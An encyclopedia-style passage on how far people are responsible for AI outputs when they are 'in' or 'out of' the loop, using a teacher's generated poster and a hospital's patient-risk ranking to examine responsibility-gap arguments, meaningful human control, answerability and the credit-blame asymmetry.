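# Human responsibility for AI outputs: being "in the loop" or "out of the loop"

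## What the distinction says

A person is "in the loop" of an artificial intelligence (AI) system if they take part in what it does, and "out of the loop" if they do not. People in moral philosophy, law and engineering often use this distinction to discuss how far users are responsible for what AI systems produce, such as pictures, letters and lists of which patients to treat first. Users put their names to many of these results, though they did not make them in any ordinary sense.

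In one version of this distinction, a person is in the loop as long as they can trace a result back to what they asked for, and out of it once they cannot. Someone who gets a picture from a short written request is in the loop, because the picture visibly answers the request. They are out of the loop when a system computes a decision from thousands of variables, because nobody can reconstruct that decision.

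### A poster and a ranking

A teacher wants a poster for the school fair. She opens an image generator, a program that turns a written description into a picture, and types "a cheerful poster for a school fair, with a cake stall and a bouncy castle". Ten seconds later she has a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or just over three million colour values. It shows the stall and the castle, but also things she didn't mention: eleven children, a spaniel, a striped awning and a clock tower. She looks the picture over, likes it and prints forty copies.

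Every morning, a system ranks the 200 patients on a hospital's wards by how likely they are to deteriorate within a day. It uses about 3,000 variables per patient, including blood results, drug doses, earlier admissions and the time between measurements. A duty doctor confirms the ranking, and a small team of nurses visits the patients in that order. One morning a man is ranked 41st, and by the time the nurses reach him he needs intensive care. The doctor can look up his record and rank afterwards, but neither she nor the company that built the system can explain why he was ranked 41st rather than fourth.

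The teacher's prompt is a coarse input, meaning an instruction that fixes only a few features of the result. Her poster is a fine-grained output, meaning it has many specific features. The prompt left most of them open, so something other than the teacher determined them. *reComposer* (2026), which presents a tool for planning an image before generating it, points out that interfaces that go straight from prompt to picture can obscure many of the decisions in between.

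The hospital's instruction, "rank these patients by risk", is also coarse because it gives only a general goal. The two cases differ in their data, since the teacher enters one sentence and gets back millions of numbers, while the hospital enters 600,000 values and gets back an ordered list of 200 names.

### Where the loop comes from

The loop was once a literal path between a person and a machine. In control engineering, a person watches a display, sees how far a machine is from where it should be, and moves a stick or a wheel to correct it. The machine responds, the display changes, and the person corrects again. In *The Human Operator in Control Systems*, a survey for NASA, Bekey (1969) gives steering a car and piloting an aircraft as examples, and dates research on such tasks to wartime work on tank turrets and anti-aircraft guns.

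In debates about robotic weapons, the phrase became a three-level scale of human control. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines an in-the-loop weapon as one that can select targets and fire only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, but an operator can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input. The US Defense Department drew similar lines in a 2012 directive but used different terms, calling an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

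Supervision can be very limited. Human Rights Watch cited an American defence system against rockets and mortars whose operator has about half a second to overrule it. The organisation counted a weapon as fully autonomous whenever the human on the loop had too small a role to matter.

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, apply the same scale to aircraft and spacecraft. They consider a human in the loop when nothing happens without the human's approval and the human has time to evaluate each proposed action. A human who is out of the loop may still give the system some initial guidance. By that definition, the teacher is out of the loop while the generator works, because she gives initial guidance and then waits, but she is back in the loop when she decides whether to print.

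*What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, illustrates the same difficulty with a missile. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which flies to the area, switches on its own radar and works out the interception. The pilot is in the loop that ends in the launch but out of the loop that guides the missile to its target. Both descriptions are correct until someone specifies which loop they mean. Software companies use the phrase more loosely. Axios, in *“Humans in the loop” make AI work, for now*, lists several industry meanings, in which people prompt the system, take over at key moments such as entering payment details, or check the finished work.

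In the usual sense, a person is in the loop if each output needs a human contribution before it takes effect. The teacher and the doctor are both in the loop in this sense. If the nurses followed the ranking automatically while the doctor watched and could step in, she would be on the loop. If nobody watched, no one would be in or on the loop. The traceability version adds a condition that to be in the loop, a person must also be able to trace the output to what they asked for. When no human can trace how the output came from the input, everyone is out of the loop, including a doctor who signs every list.

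In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) help explain how one phrase came to cover both ideas. They separate a control loop, in which instructions flow back to the machine, from an information loop, the sense people use when they keep a colleague "in the loop" about a project. The usual sense comes from the control loop. The traceability sense is closer to the information loop, since it depends on what a person is in a position to know. Wilson and colleagues would drop the metaphor for decision systems altogether, because a decision does not normally travel back to the places its data came from. That is a fair objection to the word, but it does not refute the argument about tracing, which can be made without mentioning a loop.

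### Responsible in what sense

Causal responsibility is how much a person's action contributed to an outcome, whether or not they deserve blame. The teacher has a lot of it, because the poster would not exist without her prompt. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit. Liability means being legally answerable, which may not require moral fault. For example, a court might order the hospital to compensate the man even if every member of staff acted well.

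Porter, Ryan and colleagues, who include computer scientists and lawyers at the University of York, therefore distinguish two problems. Increasingly autonomous systems may create both liability gaps and responsibility gaps. A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, although no person meets the conditions for responsibility. Keeping a human in the loop is one practical answer to responsibility gaps. The tracing argument concerns moral responsibility, although some researchers have redefined the loop in causal terms.

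### What it means to trace an output

"Tracing" covers at least three different things, and a person can manage one of them without the others.

Input-output traceability means that a person can see which features of the output correspond to which parts of the input. The bouncy castle on the poster corresponds to the words "bouncy castle", but the clock tower doesn't correspond to anything in particular. Matching becomes harder when another program rewrites the request first. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *GenTune* that designers of scenes for games and films often have a language model expand their prompts before they go to an image generator. The picture is then based on a longer text, parts of which the designer didn't write.

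Process traceability means that a person can follow the steps inside the system. Philosophers call its absence Humphreys opacity. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) defines this as the inability to survey, in good time, the steps that lead from a known input to a useful output. By this definition, opacity depends on who has to make the decision, so a process may be opaque to the doctor on duty but clear to an engineer. Schliesser adds that neither users nor engineers can survey a large language model's steps in real time.

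A system that displays its steps does not necessarily solve this. *Chain-of-Image Generation* (2025) sets two requirements for following an image generator's work. A person must be able to read each step, and the steps must cause the final picture. If the hospital's system printed "ranked 41st because of stable blood pressure" under the man's name, but blood pressure had played no part in the calculation, the doctor would have a readable explanation without process traceability.

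Tracing to a person is a separate idea, which comes from the theory of meaningful human control. The theory concerns control strong enough to keep people responsible for what a system does. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) summarises its tracing condition as requiring identifiable people who understand the system's capabilities and their own role in it. A hospital could meet this condition without following any of the calculations, for example if its medical director has tested the ranking on past patients, knows how often it is wrong and has accepted responsibility for using it. Conversely, the teacher can match a castle to a word without understanding anything about image generators.

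### The argument

The argument has no recognised founding text. Cao's paper comes close because it applies the theory of meaningful human control to generated images, but it does not compare those images with high-dimensional decisions.

1. A person is morally responsible for a result only if they had control over it and understood what they were doing.
2. Someone who works through an AI system keeps that control and understanding when they can trace the output to their input, and loses them when they cannot.
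3. People who generate images can trace the output to their input.
4. People who rely on high-dimensional decisions cannot.
5. So people who generate images are in the loop and responsible for the result, while people who rely on high-dimensional decisions are out of the loop and not responsible for it.

Philosophers mostly agree on step 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), they usually accept a control condition and a knowledge condition, each necessary for responsibility and the two together sufficient. Step 5 also relies on the two being sufficient, because it concludes that the teacher is responsible. One standard notion of control, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, is that the person could have acted otherwise. The doctor had control in this sense, because she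 could have moved the man from 41st to fourth. But she had no reason to move him, so if she escapes blame, it is more for lack of knowledge than for lack of control.

"High-dimensional" in step 4 means that the system takes many variables into account, each of which is one dimension. With two variables, such as temperature and age, the doctor could plot all 200 patients on a sheet of paper and see who stands out. She could not do this with 3,000 variables, but if the system simply gave points for each one and added them up, she could still sort the points and see which variables contributed most.

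A decision becomes hard to trace when the significance of one variable depends on others. A fever may matter more if the patient has few white blood cells and less on the day after an operation. Ten variables form 45 pairs that could interact in this way, and 3,000 form almost 4.5 million, not counting larger groups. In this argument, a high-dimensional decision is one that depends on so many variables in combination that no person can work out what each contributed.

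The argument depends mostly on step 2, and both halves of that step are open to doubt. The first half is the claim that tracing preserves control. Cao discusses a user who types "generate a cat in boots" and gets exactly that. Cao regards this as a very thin kind of responsiveness, because the system's default style and the options on the screen may have settled nearly everything else about the picture. Cao is writing about authorship, not blame, but the same worry applies to the teacher, whose request for a castle gave her no control over the clock tower. The second half is the claim that control and understanding vanish without tracing. The medical director seems to be a counterexample, since the director cannot trace any one rank but still knows a good deal about what the hospital is relying on.

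### Two black boxes

A more basic puzzle is that the image generator is as much a black box as the ranking system. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how such a program turns the prompt into points in a high-dimensional space and gradually completes a noisy sketch, using billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Hobbs and Li observe that although engineers can know every parameter in a neural network, the combined effect is so complex that the network is in practice a black box to its user. If high dimensionality makes the ranking system's outputs impossible to trace, it should make the poster impossible to trace too.

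| | The teacher's poster | The hospital's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user match the output to the request? | In part: the castle and the stall, but not the clock tower | Hardly: the doctor sees an order, but not whether it is an order of risk |
| Can anyone follow the steps inside? | Not in practice | Not in practice |
| Does someone understand the system and their own responsibility for it? | Possibly | Possibly |
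| Can the user check the result before using it? | Yes, by looking, in seconds | Only by examining the patients |

Process traceability fails at both step 3 and step 4, and tracing to a person could succeed at both, so neither distinguishes the two steps. Input-output traceability partly does. An argument that moves from "she can see the castle she asked for" to "nobody can follow the calculation" compares input-output traceability in one case with process traceability in the other.

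The last row suggests another explanation. Nearly everything the teacher cares about in a poster is visible, so she can judge it without knowing how it was made, and she can act on what she sees. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) uses image generation to distinguish three things such a user may change: the picture itself, by asking for it to be brighter; the procedure, by asking for several rough versions first; or the goal, by revising what counts as success. The doctor can also edit her list, but she can't tell from a rank of 41 whether an edit is an improvement.

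A person's signature on an AI output may mean very little. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that someone who understands nothing about the output can still satisfy a rule that only requires them to approve or reject it.

If ease of inspection is what matters, the line between images and high-dimensional decisions is in the wrong place. A system might solve an enormous sudoku by a process nobody can follow, but any patient person could check the answer. A company might set an image generator to publish ten thousand pictures a night with nobody looking at them, and each would match its prompt as well as the teacher's poster does. Inspection also has limits, since the clock tower may be a close copy of a photographer's work and the teacher could not tell by looking at it.

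## Philosophical arguments about control, knowledge and tracing

Long before image generators became popular, philosophers were arguing about machines that nobody can predict or understand. Most start from the worry behind the second half of step 2, that it seems unfair to blame a person for something they could neither foresee nor understand.

### Why a learning machine seems to leave nobody responsible

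*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this worry its name and its standard form. Like step 1, it begins with the premise that responsibility requires control and knowledge. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, since everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

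A machine that learns upsets this division because it changes its own rules while it runs. Matthias describes a lift system in an office building that adjusts itself to traffic to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the system properly, but the system's behaviour came partly from what it had learned since installation, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay.

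Matthias argues that better engineering would not remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error must make some errors. Human supervision often fails too, because the machine may have information that the supervisor lacks, or may handle too many variables too quickly for the supervisor to follow. He gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer cells. Its makers set it to miss as few cancers as possible, which means more false alarms. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, which is to serve places with no senior pathologist.

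Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what they do. He also thinks that society will keep using them, because simpler machines cannot do the same work.

Matthias's argument is about predicting a machine's behaviour beforehand, whereas step 2 is about tracing an output afterwards, and a person may be able to do one without the other. Engineers might log every change the lift system makes to itself and explain the delay the next morning, although they could not have predicted it. Nobody can explain why the man came 41st in the hospital's ranking, but if the company stopped training the system before delivering it, the hospital can run it on thousands of past patients to estimate how often it will go wrong. Matthias accepts that people can learn about a neural network by giving it test cases, but he objects that such checks are unreliable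 for a system that keeps learning in use. His argument therefore applies much better to the lifts than to a ranking system that no longer changes.

He also does not think that an error rate settles who is responsible. In a footnote, he imagines knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and he dismisses the figure because it does not guarantee that a lift will make no mistakes. This part of the argument is weak, because nobody can guarantee what a surgeon or a bus driver will do either, and hospitals and bus companies are still accountable for the people they employ.

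### The tracking and tracing conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what would keep people responsible for a machine that acts by itself. They write mainly about weapons but say their ideas apply equally to automated decisions based on machine learning. They do not think being in the loop is enough, because someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop but may have too little information and too few options to influence what happens.

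Their account builds on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. One of the two parts of guidance control is that the process leading to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that, in a broad enough range of circumstances, a person using that process would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. A person with agoraphobia may know that they ought to help someone in the street and still be unable to leave the house, so the process behind their inaction does not meet this condition.

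The process must also be the person's own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it, which means believing, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may blame or praise them for those effects. A brainwashed person might respond to reasons very well, but those reasons would be someone else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. They turn the two parts of guidance control into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

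- Tracking: the system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or equipment lie between a person and the final effect.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame or praise them for those effects because of their role.

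The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A method tracks a fact if it would report the fact when it was true and not when it was false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies well, but did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

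The hospital's ranking could fail in the same way. Suppose it had learned to rank patients higher when they had more blood tests, which doctors order for patients they are worried about. It would do well on past records, but it would reflect the doctors' worry rather than the patients' illness. A sick man whom nobody was worried about might come 41st. The hospital could discover this without following the calculation, for example by changing only the times of the blood tests in some records and checking whether the ranks changed.

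The medical director could also satisfy the tracing condition without following the calculation. The tracking condition is less precise, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons the system must track. The reasons may be those of the user, a designer or a lawmaker, and they need not be good. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack by deliberately using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon satisfies both conditions, and the commander is plainly to blame. The drawback of this flexibility is that after almost any harm, somebody could probably find a person whose reasons the system had tracked. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about which reasons are relevant, and regard this as a moral disagreement that engineers cannot settle.

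### Responsibility for outputs nobody can trace

Suppose the doctor is in a hurry and tosses a coin to decide which of two patients the nurses should visit first. Nobody can reconstruct why the coin landed on heads, and the result doesn't reflect anything she knows about the patients. But if the patient who has to wait dies, she cannot excuse herself by blaming the coin toss. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use a coin toss to argue that people who knowingly rely on a random process must accept that others will hold them accountable for the result.

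The coin case is a counterexample to the second half of step 2. The doctor has neither input-output traceability nor process traceability, but she is still responsible, because she knew what kind of process she was using and chose it anyway.

In such cases, her responsibility comes from an earlier choice. Philosophers often explain this with the example of a drunk driver, who may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes but was sober enough to know better when he started drinking. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, he would have had just as little control but would not be to blame.

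Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to situations involving several people and a machine. Pilots normally follow an automatic collision-avoidance system in an emergency because they have only a split second to act. A pilot who could have checked the system beforehand but did not may be responsible if it later leaves them unable to avoid a collision. But pilots must also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the pilot did everything reasonable and an engineer did not, the engineer may be responsible instead. On this view, designers have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

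The same applies to the doctor who confirms the ranking. She could not have worked out why the man was ranked 41st, but she or her managers could have asked how often the system misses seriously ill patients and whether it does worse with some groups. If the company concealed the answers, much of the blame would shift to it.

Even if nobody needs to trace the output, someone may still need to understand the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Nobody both understands the weapon and sees that they will have to answer for it, so the tracing condition fails and there is arguably a responsibility gap.

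An investigation might close this gap. The tracing condition only requires someone to be in a position to understand, and commanders who skipped a training course were in that position. If the army never offered a course, some person or committee probably decided against it or should have considered it. A gap would remain if the failure was spread so thinly over many people and years that nobody did anything seriously wrong.

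### Whether it is negligent to use a system nobody understands

Several philosophers doubt that AI creates any special responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, disagrees both with pessimists who want to restrict AI because of the gap and with optimists who want to bridge it. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies. For instance, people often respond to a plea of ignorance with "you should have known", which treats the ignorance itself as something to answer for. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer (2017) argue that existing moral and legal ideas about responsibility still work when AI is involved. Königs (2022) accepts that gaps may arise but thinks they need not worry anyone much.

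*“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (Champagne, 2025) quotes and criticises Königs's view that a machine's autonomy does not excuse the people behind it. On this view, a manufacturer, programmer or operator is to blame if their negligence, recklessness or malice led the machine to cause harm. Negligence means taking less care than one reasonably should, and recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

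This suggests a reply to Matthias. People who deploy a system they cannot predict usually know that they cannot predict it, so they know it might do serious harm, even if they do not know when or to whom. Exposing others to such a risk without a good reason is reckless, and failing to find out how large the risk is may be negligent. So the ignorance that seemed to excuse the deployers is part of what they did wrong.

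The reply is persuasive for systems that nobody has tested, but it does not show that using a system one cannot understand is always wrong. A person can know how risky something is without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they were not reckless, because they had plenty of evidence about its effects on patients.

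Suppose nurses reach 88 of every 100 deteriorating patients in time when they choose the order of their visits themselves, and 92 when they use the system's ranking. A hospital that knew this, kept checking the figures and told its staff about the system's weaknesses would have a good reason to use the system. Nurses would still reach eight patients too late, but this would not show that anyone had been negligent. Without the ranking, they might even have reached some of those eight in time, perhaps including the man ranked 41st.

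Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, would say there is no responsibility gap here. In their view, either nobody is to blame for a harm, in which case no blame is missing, or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. In a later paper, *Artificial agents* (2024), Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the problem a "control gap", a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have. Unlike a responsibility gap, a control gap can exist before anyone has been hurt, so a hospital could look for one before switching a system on.

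Champagne defends the gap theorists. He argues that Königs cannot ask engineers to foresee and limit what an autonomous machine will do, because a machine whose actions they could foresee would not be truly autonomous. When a malfunction causes harm, people normally infer that the manufacturer was negligent. But an autonomous machine that causes harm may be working as intended, because its makers meant it to make its own choices. He compares such a machine to the cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cowboys who decide where to fly.

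The comparison does not help his case much. A police force that gave its officers such revolvers would be reckless because nobody could know where the bullets would go. Champagne says that people can refuse to release autonomous robots, or can demand in advance that whoever releases them take responsibility for what the robots do. He also says that nobody has yet built a robot that is autonomous in his strict sense, which resembles free will. The hospital's ranking is not such a robot, so conclusions about those robots may not apply to it. People can recognise negligence without waiting for a malfunction, just as they can blame a drunk driver who gets home safely.

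Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, offer a better defence. They argue that the sceptics have concentrated on culpability, or whether anyone deserves blame, which is only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. People may also become unable to explain their own decisions to one another, public bodies may become unable to explain theirs to citizens, and people who build or use AI may fail to notice their duties, or lack the means or motivation to carry them out. The hospital might therefore be blameless for the man's deterioration and still be unable to give him a useful explanation of why the nurses came so late. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also divides the concept, replacing it with "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

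John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs or fails somebody, and the person who has to decide may suffer badly for it. Handing the decision to a machine could spare them this. A nurse who had to choose between two patients every morning might agree, but the patient who came second might not, and would probably still want a person to talk to about the decision.

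### Answering for harm without being to blame

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, bases his account of AI on the idea that a person may have to answer for a harm even if they do not deserve blame for it. He calls a person morally answerable when others can sensibly ask them to give reasons for what they did. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

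Kiener takes his main example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child, though he was driving carefully and could not have foreseen the accident. If he shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him, most people would be appalled. Kiener thinks this is because the driver owes the child's parents an answer. He should acknowledge his part in the accident and tell them what care he took, even if he can say little more than "I did my best, but I failed."

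This rests on the legal philosopher John Gardner's principle that when a person fails to do what a reason required, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who promised his children a day at the beach today but cannot take them has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had a reason to keep pedestrians safe, and when he could not, it became a reason to answer to the family.

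If the lorry drives itself, many people may meet Kiener's conditions. Software engineers wrote the code, testers looked for rare failures, and designers decided when the system should alert the person inside. That person also had a duty to stay reasonably attentive. Kiener therefore thinks AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few, and that the difficulty is dealing with all of them.

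Being answerable in Kiener's sense does not depend on tracing. Even without knowing why the man came 41st, the duty doctor could tell his family why the hospital uses the ranking, what she checked that morning and what she would do differently. But her answer would be worth little if she had signed the list without understanding anything about it. When an AI system shapes someone's judgment, that person can give reasons for trusting the system or for the particular decision, and the family may reasonably want both.

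Kiener discusses a competing view from David Shoemaker, who holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, so the unlucky lorry driver is not answerable for the child's death. Kiener acknowledges that his own argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive proof. In practice, a dozen people could each tell the family that they did their best, and the family may be no closer to finding out whether someone was careless.

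Porter and colleagues point to the opposite danger, that one person takes all the blame. The human in the loop is often causally closest to the harm, so it is easy to treat them as solely responsible, morally or legally. Porter and colleagues regard this as scapegoating when the person had little control or knowledge, and note that researchers have raised the concern about cars, defence and healthcare. Signing a list does not make the duty doctor more responsible than the people who bought the system, although it does make her easy to identify.

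### Tracing an output one could not have changed

According to the first half of step 2, people keep control and understanding when they can trace an output. A case from Matthias's paper suggests otherwise. A technician on Earth drives a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says the technician is not responsible, because they had too little control.

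In a variant of the case, the weather is clear and the vehicle steers itself by one simple rule, which the technician knows by heart. The technician can see the vehicle and the hole on the screen and understands exactly why the rule will send the vehicle in. The technician has perfect traceability but no control, because by the time a command to stop reaches Mars, the vehicle will be at the bottom of the hole.

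The hospital could put its doctor in a similar position by replacing the ranking system with a points table so simple that she could work out every patient's score by hand, and forbidding her to change the order. She would know exactly why the man came 41st. If she reported her concerns and her managers ignored them, it would be strange to hold her responsible for his place on the list merely because she understood it.

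People are sometimes responsible for what they could not have changed. Suppose the doctor is free to reorder the list and deliberately puts a patient she dislikes at the bottom, unaware that a software fault would have put him there anyway. She could not have changed his position, but she is still to blame for what she did. Fischer and Ravizza's theory explains why, because it bases responsibility on the process that actually led to the action, which here was her own decision. The Mars technician's case is different because the fall did not result from any decision the technician made.

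Traceability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility, but it can still be good evidence of it. A person who can see how an output relates to their request is more likely to notice a mistake, and if they also have the time and authority to correct it, they have less excuse for letting it through.

### Credit and blame for the same picture

The arguments so far have mostly been about blame, but the teacher's poster is more likely to earn her compliments, and the standards for deserving credit are different. *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann et al., 2023) argues that people who use generative AI can deserve blame for bad outputs without deserving the same degree of credit for good ones.

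Danaher, one of the co-authors, quotes the central passage on his blog, *Philosophical Disquisitions* (2023). People can deserve blame for an unintended bad result if they were reckless or negligent, but they deserve credit for a good result only if they made an effort, showed some talent or sacrificed something. Generative AI lets people produce good results with very little of any of these, which makes credit harder to earn, while carelessness remains just as easy. The paper's main example is text. Someone who publishes a chatbot's false statement without checking it can deserve blame for the harm it does, but would have deserved hardly any credit if the text had been excellent.

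The same is true of the poster. If parents admire the striped awning, the teacher cannot take much credit for it, since she did not ask for an awning and did nothing to produce one. If one of the eleven children in the picture is an offensive caricature, she did not ask for that either, but she looked the picture over and printed forty copies, and she should have noticed. So she is responsible for the caricature in a way that she is not responsible for the awning.

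The question "Is the teacher responsible for the image?" may therefore have two answers. Porter and colleagues distinguish attributability, which means being the author of something, from accountability, which means being open to moral sanction for it. The teacher is the poster's author only in a thin sense, but she is fully accountable for putting it on the wall. The conclusion in step 5 of the tracing argument, that people who generate images are "responsible for the result", could mean either. The clock tower and the awning are evidence against it if it means authorship. It may be true if it means accountability, but the reason is that she could inspect the poster and chose to use it.

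The asymmetry has limits. Credit can rise with effort, so the teacher would deserve some credit if she had spent a weekend on the poster, comparing two hundred versions and correcting the lighting. Blame also depends on what a reasonable check would have found, so she would not deserve blame for a copied clock tower that she had no way of recognising. Such asymmetries also arise without AI. A newspaper editor who prints a reporter's brilliant article gets only a little of the credit, but may get much of the blame if the article is false and the editor never asked for evidence.

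Nyholm (2025), in *The Future of Human Responsibility*, argues that philosophers should also consider people's motives. The criteria for praise and blame differ, and so do people's incentives, because most people like praise and prefer to avoid blame. If the ranking helps the nurses save a patient, several people at the hospital may be happy to say that they were in the loop, but if a patient dies, the same people may say that nobody could have understood the system.

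### Whether a prompter controls the details

Philosophers of art ask a similar question about whose achievement a generated picture is. They disagree about what the generator contributes and how much control a user needs to deserve credit for the picture. Copyright law raises a related question but applies its own tests.

Claire Anscomb argued in 2022 that image generators are not artists, because they do not seem able to intend to make art. But she thinks they produce many of a picture's features without human intervention and not by accident, so they may deserve some of the credit for producing the work. On this view, the clock tower on the teacher's poster is partly the generator's contribution.

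Young and Terrone (2024), in *Growing the Image*, reject this. They imagine one person pouring wine into a glass while another photographs the splashes. Neither controls the ripples, but nobody would give the wine credit for the photographs, so acting without direct human control is not enough to earn credit. The example is not quite fair to Anscomb, since wine does not respond to requests as an image generator does. Young and Terrone anticipate this kind of reply and answer that a procedure without intentions is too different from a human artist for the two to be co-authors.

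They also doubt that a generator is simply a tool. A drum machine can run by itself, but it plays the rhythm its user has set, and if it does something unexpected it is probably broken. Midjourney, the image generator they discuss, surprises its users even when it is working properly. A watercolour painter cannot control exactly how the paint soaks into the paper, but decides where each object goes and how large it is. Someone who types "watercolour painting of a London street" leaves the houses, the people and the style of painting to the program.

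Young and Terrone compare the user of an image generator to a gardener. A gardener who plants sunflower seeds will get sunflowers, but cannot decide the exact shape of each flower. She can prune a bush, see how it grows and prune it again, much as a user changes a prompt and generates another picture. Young and Terrone call this weak control, and think it is enough for a gardener or a prompter to leave a personal mark on the work, and so to count as an artist.

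The comparison suits someone who works on a picture over many rounds. The teacher typed one sentence and accepted the first result, so she is more like someone who scatters mixed seeds and comes back in summer. A user's control also depends on the software. Young and Terrone say that a user cannot ask Midjourney for a sunflower that fills exactly one third of the picture, but newer tools such as reComposer let people plan an image before they generate it. A user who fixes the position of each object has control more like a painter's.

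Cross, in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, thinks the dispute between Anscomb and those who call the generator a tool rests on a shared assumption that the finished picture is what matters. He calls this the production paradigm. It fits the case of Jason Allen, who won first prize in an amateur digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a Midjourney picture. Allen spent hours refining his prompt, edited the result in other software and had it printed on canvas. Cross points out that a photographer could in principle know exactly how a filter will change a photograph, but Allen could not have known exactly how a change to his prompt would alter the picture. If the achievement lies in the picture, this lack of control seems to reduce Allen's share of it.

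But some artists use generators for what Cross calls exploration. They want to find out how a program represents the world, and the pictures record what they find. Cross compares this to *Rhythm 0*, a 1974 performance in which Marina Abramović laid out objects ranging from flowers to a gun and invited the audience to use them on her as they liked. Her achievement was to set up the situation. She did not control what people did during the six hours, and some of them assaulted her, but she had claimed full responsibility for the outcome in advance.

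Sofia Crespo's series *Critically Extant* (2022) is a similar case. Crespo prompted an image generator for pictures of endangered and extinct species. The results fail as illustrations because they look very little like the animals and plants, and no word in her prompts explains any particular wrong detail. On Cross's account, she can still take credit for the work, because she chose to request these pictures and to show people how bad the results were.

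## Formal definitions and measures of the human share

The arguments about the poster and the ranking use words like "control" and "contribution" without measuring either. Some researchers have tried to define exactly what puts a person in the loop. Others calculate how much of a result came from the person rather than the machine.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the usual distinction between "in" and "on" the loop in causal terms. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without them. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but they can prevent, change or override it.

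Levels 5 and 6 on one well-known scale of automation can look very similar in practice. At level 5, the computer acts if a human approves, and at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the levels differ in kind, because a human who does nothing stops the computer at level 5 but not at level 6.

The teacher and the duty doctor are both gates. The doctor's required signature counts even if she never reads what she signs or can't trace the ranking.

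Suppose instead that the nurses set off at eight unless she objects. She is now on the loop, and if she studies the list and leaves it alone, she has no causal effect on that day's visits. Her attention still has some value, because she would have stopped a bad list. If she steps in, she becomes necessary for that list, though not for the process in general.

People can also be on the loop before or after the AI produces a ranking. The medical director might review a month of rankings and ask for changes, which Baum and Laux call asynchronous involvement. The director might also set a rule in advance that anyone with very low blood pressure goes in the top ten, which they call anticipatory involvement.

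Oversight takes more than being in the right position. Overseers also need preparation, the ability to monitor the system and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks, and some independence. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system in intensive care for so long that her judgment of danger has come to match its warnings. She can still override it, but she may miss the same patients it does.

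### Counting the machine's questions

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is an imaginary computer that can pause, ask an outside source, called the oracle, a question and continue with the answer. Mathematicians use these machines to study how one problem "reduces" to another, meaning that answers to the second would be enough to solve the first. Chiodo and colleagues make a person the oracle.

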